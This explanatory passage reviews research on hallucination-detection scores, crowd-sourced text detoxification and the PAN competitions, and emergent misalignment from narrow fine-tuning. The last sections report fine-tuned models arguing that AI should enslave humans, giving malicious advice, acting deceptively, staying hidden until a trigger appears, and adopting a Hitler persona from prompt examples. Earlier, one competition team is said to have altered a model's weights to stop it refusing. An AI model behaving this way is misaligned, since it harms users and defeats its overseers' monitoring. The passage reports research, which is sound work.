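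The tests covered 16 language models and 9,359 claims from human-labelled texts in English, French, German and Spanish. CCP still had the best ROC-AUC, with KTC slightly behind. KTC reached its best result with a 5.6% overhead on an ordinary processor, while CCP needed 46% on a graphics processor for comparable accuracy. Shrinking CCP's entailment model did not improve the trade-off between accuracy and overhead, contrary to what Fadeeva and colleagues had found on English biographies.

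When thresholds were strict enough to limit false alarms, catching at most 20% of the false claims, an average of 78% of the claims KTC flagged were false, compared with 69% for CCP. Most false claims would go unflagged with either method. Dentan and colleagues picked the best settings for each method on the same data they used for this comparison, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic. They then ran KTC's eight best settings on 4,673 further texts and found a similar balance of speed and accuracy.

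### When an early error makes later words look certain

CCP and KTC examine the alternatives to each word, given the text before it. If that text contains an error, the words that follow from the error can look reliable. For example, when asked which language has the most speakers worldwide among those that are not official in the United States, Llama-3.1 8B answers "Spanish is the language with the highest number...". Only "Spanish" has a low probability. The rest mostly repeats the question, so the model gives those tokens high probabilities and the wrong answer looks certain overall.

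Vazhentsev, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *Unconditional Truthfulness*, address this problem with a method called Trainable Attention-based Dependency (TAD). Panchenko is again a coauthor. They start from a simplified case in which each token is either true (T) or false (F) and depends only on the one before it:

$$p(y_i = T) = p(y_i = T \mid y_{i-1} = T)\,p(y_{i-1} = T) + p(y_i = T \mid y_{i-1} = F)\,\big(1 - p(y_{i-1} = T)\big)$$

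Suppose the previous token has a 0.4 chance of being true, and the language model gives the current token a probability of 0.95. The 0.95 assumes that the earlier text is true. If the current token would have only a 0.1 chance of being true after an error, a number the language model does not provide, its overall chance of being true is 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.44.

In an earlier version of the paper, Vazhentsev, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) trained a regression model to estimate the missing number, looking back one token. The 2025 version drops the formula and predicts each token's confidence directly. Its inputs are the probabilities of the current token and up to ten earlier ones, the attention weights between them, and the earlier tokens' confidence scores. The uncertainty of the whole answer is 1 minus the average token confidence.

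To train the regression, Vazhentsev and colleagues had the language model answer questions with known reference answers, scored each answer's quality, and used that score as the target for every token in the answer. If training also supplied the true quality score as the "earlier confidence", the regression could copy it and would then fail on new answers, which have no such score. The team therefore trains in two stages. The first model uses only token probabilities. The second adds the attention weights and the first model's predictions for earlier tokens. On Llama, the two-stage version had an average Prediction Rejection Ratio (PRR) of 0.545, compared with 0.238 for the one-stage version, which did worse than sequence probability.

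It is less clear why attention should help. The paper illustrates this with a single example, a wrong answer naming the Sahara as the world's largest desert (Antarctica is larger). One part of the network that usually attends strongly to the preceding token did so much less at "The Sahara". In a test on Llama, attention without probabilities gave an average PRR of 0.542, and probabilities without attention gave 0.519. However, the results for probabilities without attention are identical to those for a version that looks back only one token, on all seven datasets for which the paper reports both. One of the two rows may be a copying error, so the benefit of attention is uncertain.

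### What training costs when the task changes

The main experiments covered three language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and eleven datasets of summaries, translations and answers to questions. The first three columns of the table give the average PRR when each trained method learned from examples in the same dataset it was tested on. For the last two columns, the team trained the methods only on question-answering data and tested them with Llama, either on a question-answering dataset left out of training or on summaries and translations. Sheeps and Lookback Lens are trained detectors from other groups, while sequence probability and SAR need no training.

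| Method | Llama-3.1 8B | Gemma-2 9B | Qwen-2.5 7B | Llama, unseen questions | Llama, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAD | 0.545 | 0.557 | 0.563 | 0.434 | 0.107 |
| Sheeps | 0.510 | 0.457 | 0.490 | 0.312 | 0.039 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.499 | 0.530 | 0.523 | 0.267 | 0.088 |
| Token-level density | 0.481 | 0.484 | 0.454 | 0.316 | 0.323 |
| Sequence probability | 0.336 | 0.343 | 0.291 | 0.419 | 0.299 |
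| SAR | 0.258 | 0.311 | 0.296 | 0.377 | 0.176 |

With training data from the right task, TAD was clearly the best method, and it added only 5% to the running time. Methods that generate several answers and compare them added 420% to 580%. CCP averaged 0.287 on Llama, below sequence probability, so its advantage on single claims did not extend to whole answers. TAD could in principle score single claims too, but these experiments tested only whole answers.

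TAD's advantage nearly disappears on questions from datasets it hasn't trained on. On the five question-answering datasets in that test, TAD averages 0.559 when it has trained on the dataset and 0.434 when it hasn't. Sequence probability gets 0.419 with no training, and beats TAD on the exam and mathematics questions. On summaries and translations, TAD falls from 0.530 to 0.107, far below sequence probability. A company that trained TAD on customer questions and then wanted to check summaries would be better off using sequence probability, the simplest baseline. To retrain TAD, the company would need new reference answers. The team used between 408 and 2,000 training examples per dataset.

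The density method in the table is the per-token version of Mahalanobis distance from *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness*, which Panchenko also co-wrote. With matching training data, it scores lower than TAD on all three models, but on new tasks it scores 0.323, better than sequence probability at 0.299. Vazhentsev and colleagues write that all trained methods did significantly worse than sequence probability on these tasks, but their own figures for the density method contradict this.

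Its lead comes mostly from one set of news summaries (CNN/DailyMail), where it scored 0.482 after training on questions but 0.248 after training on the summaries. It is hard to see why training on questions should nearly double the score. On translation it scored 0.364, below sequence probability at 0.459.

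## Toxic text and misalignment from narrow examples

An uncertainty score can show that an answer may be false, but not whether it is abusive or dangerous. Panchenko and his colleagues addressed abusive language through text detoxification, which means rewriting it in neutral terms. For example, changing "moron" to "person" in "so why would anyone believe this moron?" removes the insult but keeps the question, which would be lost if a moderator deleted the sentence.

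One way to train a model for this is to show it many rude sentences paired with neutral versions. Such pairs rarely occur naturally, so for *ParaDetox* (2022), Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues paid crowd workers to write them. Panchenko is one of the paper's eight authors.

### Paying for polite versions

The team took 7,000 toxic sentences each from Reddit, Twitter and Jigsaw, a public collection of toxic comments. In the first of three online tasks, workers rewrote a sentence or marked it as impossible to rewrite. In the second, workers judged whether the new version had the same meaning, and in the third, whether it still contained insults or swear words. The team paid for a rewrite only if it passed both checks, and for a "can't rewrite" answer only if another worker agreed. These checks replaced the expert reviewers that an earlier, similar project had used.

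Workers produced 20,437 rewrites of 12,610 sentences, for about $800. The other 40% of the sentences yielded no usable rewrite. Some were not toxic or made no sense, and others were offensive in content as well as wording, such as "Are you that dumb you can't figure it out?" Workers mostly made small changes, averaging 1.36 edits per sentence. Some overcorrected, replacing neutral words such as "dead" with euphemisms, and a model trained on their rewrites could learn to do the same.

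*Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (2024) later defined the task more narrowly, counting only vulgar or profane wording as toxic and excluding deep insults and hate. Its annotators still produced neutral versions of only 1,103 of 3,521 German sentences and 1,000 of 2,995 Amharic ones. Much abusive text has no polite equivalent, so detoxification can't replace other moderation.

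### Scoring tone, meaning and fluency

Logacheva and colleagues scored rewrites with three automatic measures. A toxicity classifier gives the share of outputs that are no longer toxic. A second model turns the original and the rewrite into lists of numbers and compares them to approximate how similar the two are in meaning. A third model, trained on the CoLA grammar dataset, gives the share of fluent sentences. They multiply the three measures to get a joint score.

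Six language researchers then judged a sample of 200 sentences, answering yes or no on each of the same three points. The joint score here is the share of rewrites that passed all three.

| System | Automatic meaning | Automatic joint | Human tone | Human meaning | Human fluency | Human joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting swear words | 0.93 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| CondBERT | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
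| ParaGeDi | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.87 | 0.37 |
| BART, trained on ParaDetox | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| BART, trained on 1,393 existing paraphrases | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.50 |

CondBERT replaces toxic words one at a time, and ParaGeDi rewrites whole sentences, both without training on toxic-neutral pairs. BART is a small language model that the team trained on such pairs. For the last row, the pairs came from an existing collection of paraphrases, which crowd workers had filtered.

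Training on ParaDetox gave the best result on both joint scores, but the automatic score greatly understated its lead. CondBERT turned "your types of examples are idiotic" into a sentence calling them "very interesting". It kept most of the words, which probably explains why the automatic measure scored CondBERT 0.77 for preserving meaning, while people scored it 0.25. The automatic joint score also rated BART's rewrites above the human ones, 0.68 to 0.66.

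These discrepancies weaken the paper's conclusion that 1,000 pairs are enough for good detoxification. BART reached an automatic joint score of 0.62 with 1,000 pairs, but CondBERT and ParaGeDi got the same score and did badly with human judges. The last row of the table is better evidence. BART trained on 1,393 pairs of a different kind satisfied the judges half the time, more often than any system trained without pairs but well short of 0.76.

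### The TextDetox competitions

*MultiParaDetox* (2024) extended the collection method to Russian, Ukrainian and Spanish. TextDetox, a public competition in the long-running PAN series on text analysis, then covered these three languages plus English, German, Chinese, Arabic, Hindi and Amharic. Panchenko coauthored the organisers' report, *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2024* (Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2024).

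The automatic score averaged a product over the $n$ test sentences:

$$J = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{STA}_i \cdot \mathrm{SIM}_i \cdot \mathrm{ChrF1}_i$$

STA measures how neutral the tone is, and SIM measures how similar the meaning is. ChrF1, which replaced the fluency classifier, measures how many short character sequences the output shares with a human rewrite. A good rewrite that uses different words from the human's therefore scores poorly. If it scores 0.9 for tone, 0.9 for meaning and 0.4 for overlap, the product of the three scores is 0.32.

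Crowd workers also rated the output of 17 teams on 100 sentences per language, and their ratings decided the final ranking. SmurfCat, which had won the automatic ranking, came second with 0.741. It fine-tuned (further trained) a multilingual model, mT0-XL, on paired sentences, then picked the best of several rewrites using models for tone and meaning like those in the official score. SomethingAwful came first with 0.774, though it had been sixth in the automatic ranking. For every language except Amharic, it prompted Llama 3 70B with ten examples. The team had first altered the model's weights to stop it refusing requests, presumably because safety training can make a model refuse to handle abusive text.

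Human and automatic scores differed even more within single languages. In English, a team that prompted the Chinese chatbot Kimi had the best score in human evaluation, 0.907, above the 0.885 for human-written rewrites. Its automatic score was 0.408, far below SmurfCat's 0.602. In Chinese, the human-written rewrites scored 0.925 in human evaluation and 0.201 in automatic evaluation.

The 2025 edition added Italian, French, Hebrew, Japanese, Tatar and Hinglish (a mix of Hindi and English), but provided no training pairs for them. *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025* (Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues, 2025) reports that a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 3 12B came first on both the original nine languages, with a score of 0.685, and the new six, with 0.643. Human rewrites scored about 0.85.

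A fine-tuned mT0 model from the previous year scored 0.675 on the nine languages it was trained on, compared with 0.637 for GPT-4. On the six new languages, its score fell to 0.572, close to GPT-4's average of 0.579, and each model scored higher on three of them. Dementieva and colleagues nevertheless write that GPT-4 clearly outperformed mT0 on the new languages.

The organisers had also revised the automatic score, and the new version is hard to interpret. Copying the toxic sentence unchanged scored 0.475 on the original languages, more than two thirds of the winning score. In 2024, copying scored 0.126.

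The organisers scored the 2025 entries without human raters, using Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on earlier human ratings to judge tone and meaning. They found no language model that judged fluency well, as none correlated with human ratings above 0.35. By this second scoring, some entries beat the human rewrites in English, Spanish, Russian, Ukrainian and Hebrew. This is weak evidence that readers would prefer the machine versions, given how much human and automatic rankings differed in 2024.

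The 2025 edition of the detoxification task seems to be the latest at PAN, since it is not among the five tasks listed in *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026). *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025), a nine-language study of how to score detoxification, recommends that detoxification tools suggest wording rather than enforce it. Rewrites can still reverse a writer's meaning, so it seems sensible to let the writer reject them.

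### How insecure code led to broadly harmful answers

A detoxifier rewrites toxic wording, so it leaves dangerous advice in polite language unchanged. Training on largely unrelated data can lead a model to give such advice. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to produce insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. On questions unrelated to programming, the model then argued that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. Emergent misalignment is this kind of broad harmful behaviour in a model trained on bad examples of only one narrow kind.

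The most informative control kept the insecure code but added a harmless reason for it, such as a computer security lesson, and the broad misalignment did not appear. Insecure code alone therefore doesn't explain the effect, and the writer's implied purpose seems to matter.

In their conference slides, Betley and colleagues also report results for base models, which have had no instruction tuning. The table gives the share of misaligned answers after fine-tuning on each kind of code.

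| Labels in the prompt | Secure code | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Two users | 1.6% | 5.6% |
| User and assistant | 2.6% | 58.2% |

Insecure code raised the rate in both cases, but far more when the labels presented the model as an assistant. According to the slides, the effect grows with dataset size, can stay hidden until a trigger appears in the prompt, and differs from the effect of training a model to stop refusing requests. Prompts that resemble the training data, such as requests for an answer in Python, also produce more misalignment.

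*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on Betley and colleagues' earlier conclusion that the training data must contain hidden malicious intent. The paper reports fine-tuning models on people's answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones caused some, and those are unlikely to contain malicious intent. Fine-tuning on ordinary data can also erode a model's earlier safety training, which may account for part of the effect.

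### Why the broad change is easier to learn

Soligo and colleagues (2026) showed in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* that a model trained on bad medical advice can learn to give bad advice only about medicine, but that training had to push it towards this. They added a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Such a penalty can keep a model's other answers close to what they were while it learns the harmful task.

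Soligo and colleagues found that the general solution fitted the training data better than the narrow one, held up better under disturbances and had more influence on the kind of text the model first learned from. One way to picture this is that "give bad advice" is a simpler rule than "give bad advice, but only about medicine". In a survey registered before the results, experts failed to predict emergent misalignment.

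Zhang and colleagues' experiments fit this account. They trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice with different learning schedules (how the size of the training steps changes over time). No schedule produced a model that learned the advice equally well and behaved clearly better elsewhere. However, they did not change the training objective, which Soligo and colleagues had to do to get the narrow solution.

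Soligo and colleagues also report that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets develop the same internal direction for misalignment, which one could monitor or suppress. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that this holds only for similar kinds of data. In one model, the directions learned from bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical. For bad medical advice and insecure code it was -0.04, so the two directions were unrelated. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned. A monitor built from one dataset could therefore miss misalignment from another.

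Li and colleagues argue that the effect is more predictable than its name suggests. Before any harmful training, they measured how far each test prompt was from the training prompts inside the model. After training, the models gave more harmful answers to the closer prompts, with an average rank correlation of -0.73 between distance and harmfulness. This figure probably overstates how well distance predicts the harmfulness of a single answer, because the team averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the best-performing layer of each model.

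Claims about how easily a model recovers also need care, because differences in answer length can affect the results. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment by training a model on risky financial advice, then trained it on safe advice. The model seemed to recover after 40 examples and to resist a second round of harmful training, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team matched the lengths, the model became misaligned again in the second round.

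### Can examples in a prompt do the same?

All these experiments changed the model's weights, unlike in-context learning, where a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt. Betley and colleagues state in their slides that they could not reproduce emergent misalignment with in-context learning. Panchenko later co-authored a paper, first posted in October 2025, reporting that narrow examples in a prompt can also produce broad misalignment. Its experiments are not described here.

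In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Berczi, Kim and colleagues tested a related effect. They filled a prompt with harmless facts about Hitler's life, written as questions and answers, without naming him. After about ten facts, Llama 3.3 70B began to identify itself as Hitler. Its average alignment score on five unrelated questions fell from about 92 out of 100 to 53. On a broader set of 38 questions, the score fell less, from 91 to 74.

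The team explains the sudden switch by treating the facts as evidence for a persona:

$$\log O(\text{persona} \mid \text{data}) = \text{prior} + \Delta_{\text{fine-tuning}} + \Delta_{\text{prompt}}$$

Here $O$ is the odds that the model adopts the persona, and each $\Delta$ is the evidence from one source. As an invented example, suppose the prior log odds are -6 and each fact in the prompt adds 1. The chance that the model adopts the persona is then about 5% after three facts, 50% after six and 95% after nine.

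If the two sources of evidence add up in this way, a prompt should also be able to undo fine-tuning. The team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to adopt the persona, then put ordinary assistant answers in its prompt. The prompt recovered 68% of the lost alignment when fine-tuning had made two passes through the training data, but only 14% when it had made five.

The facts in the Hitler experiment identify a man with notorious views, so a model that imitates him will give terrible answers without having generalised from any bad behaviour in the examples. The experiment therefore does not directly test emergent misalignment, and its result is compatible with Betley and colleagues' failure to produce that effect with a prompt.

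The method also failed on three datasets about German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names, all of which had changed models' behaviour when used for fine-tuning. Even 90 examples in the prompt produced essentially no change of persona. Berczi and colleagues suggest that the method works only when the examples point to a character that is well represented in the model's training data.
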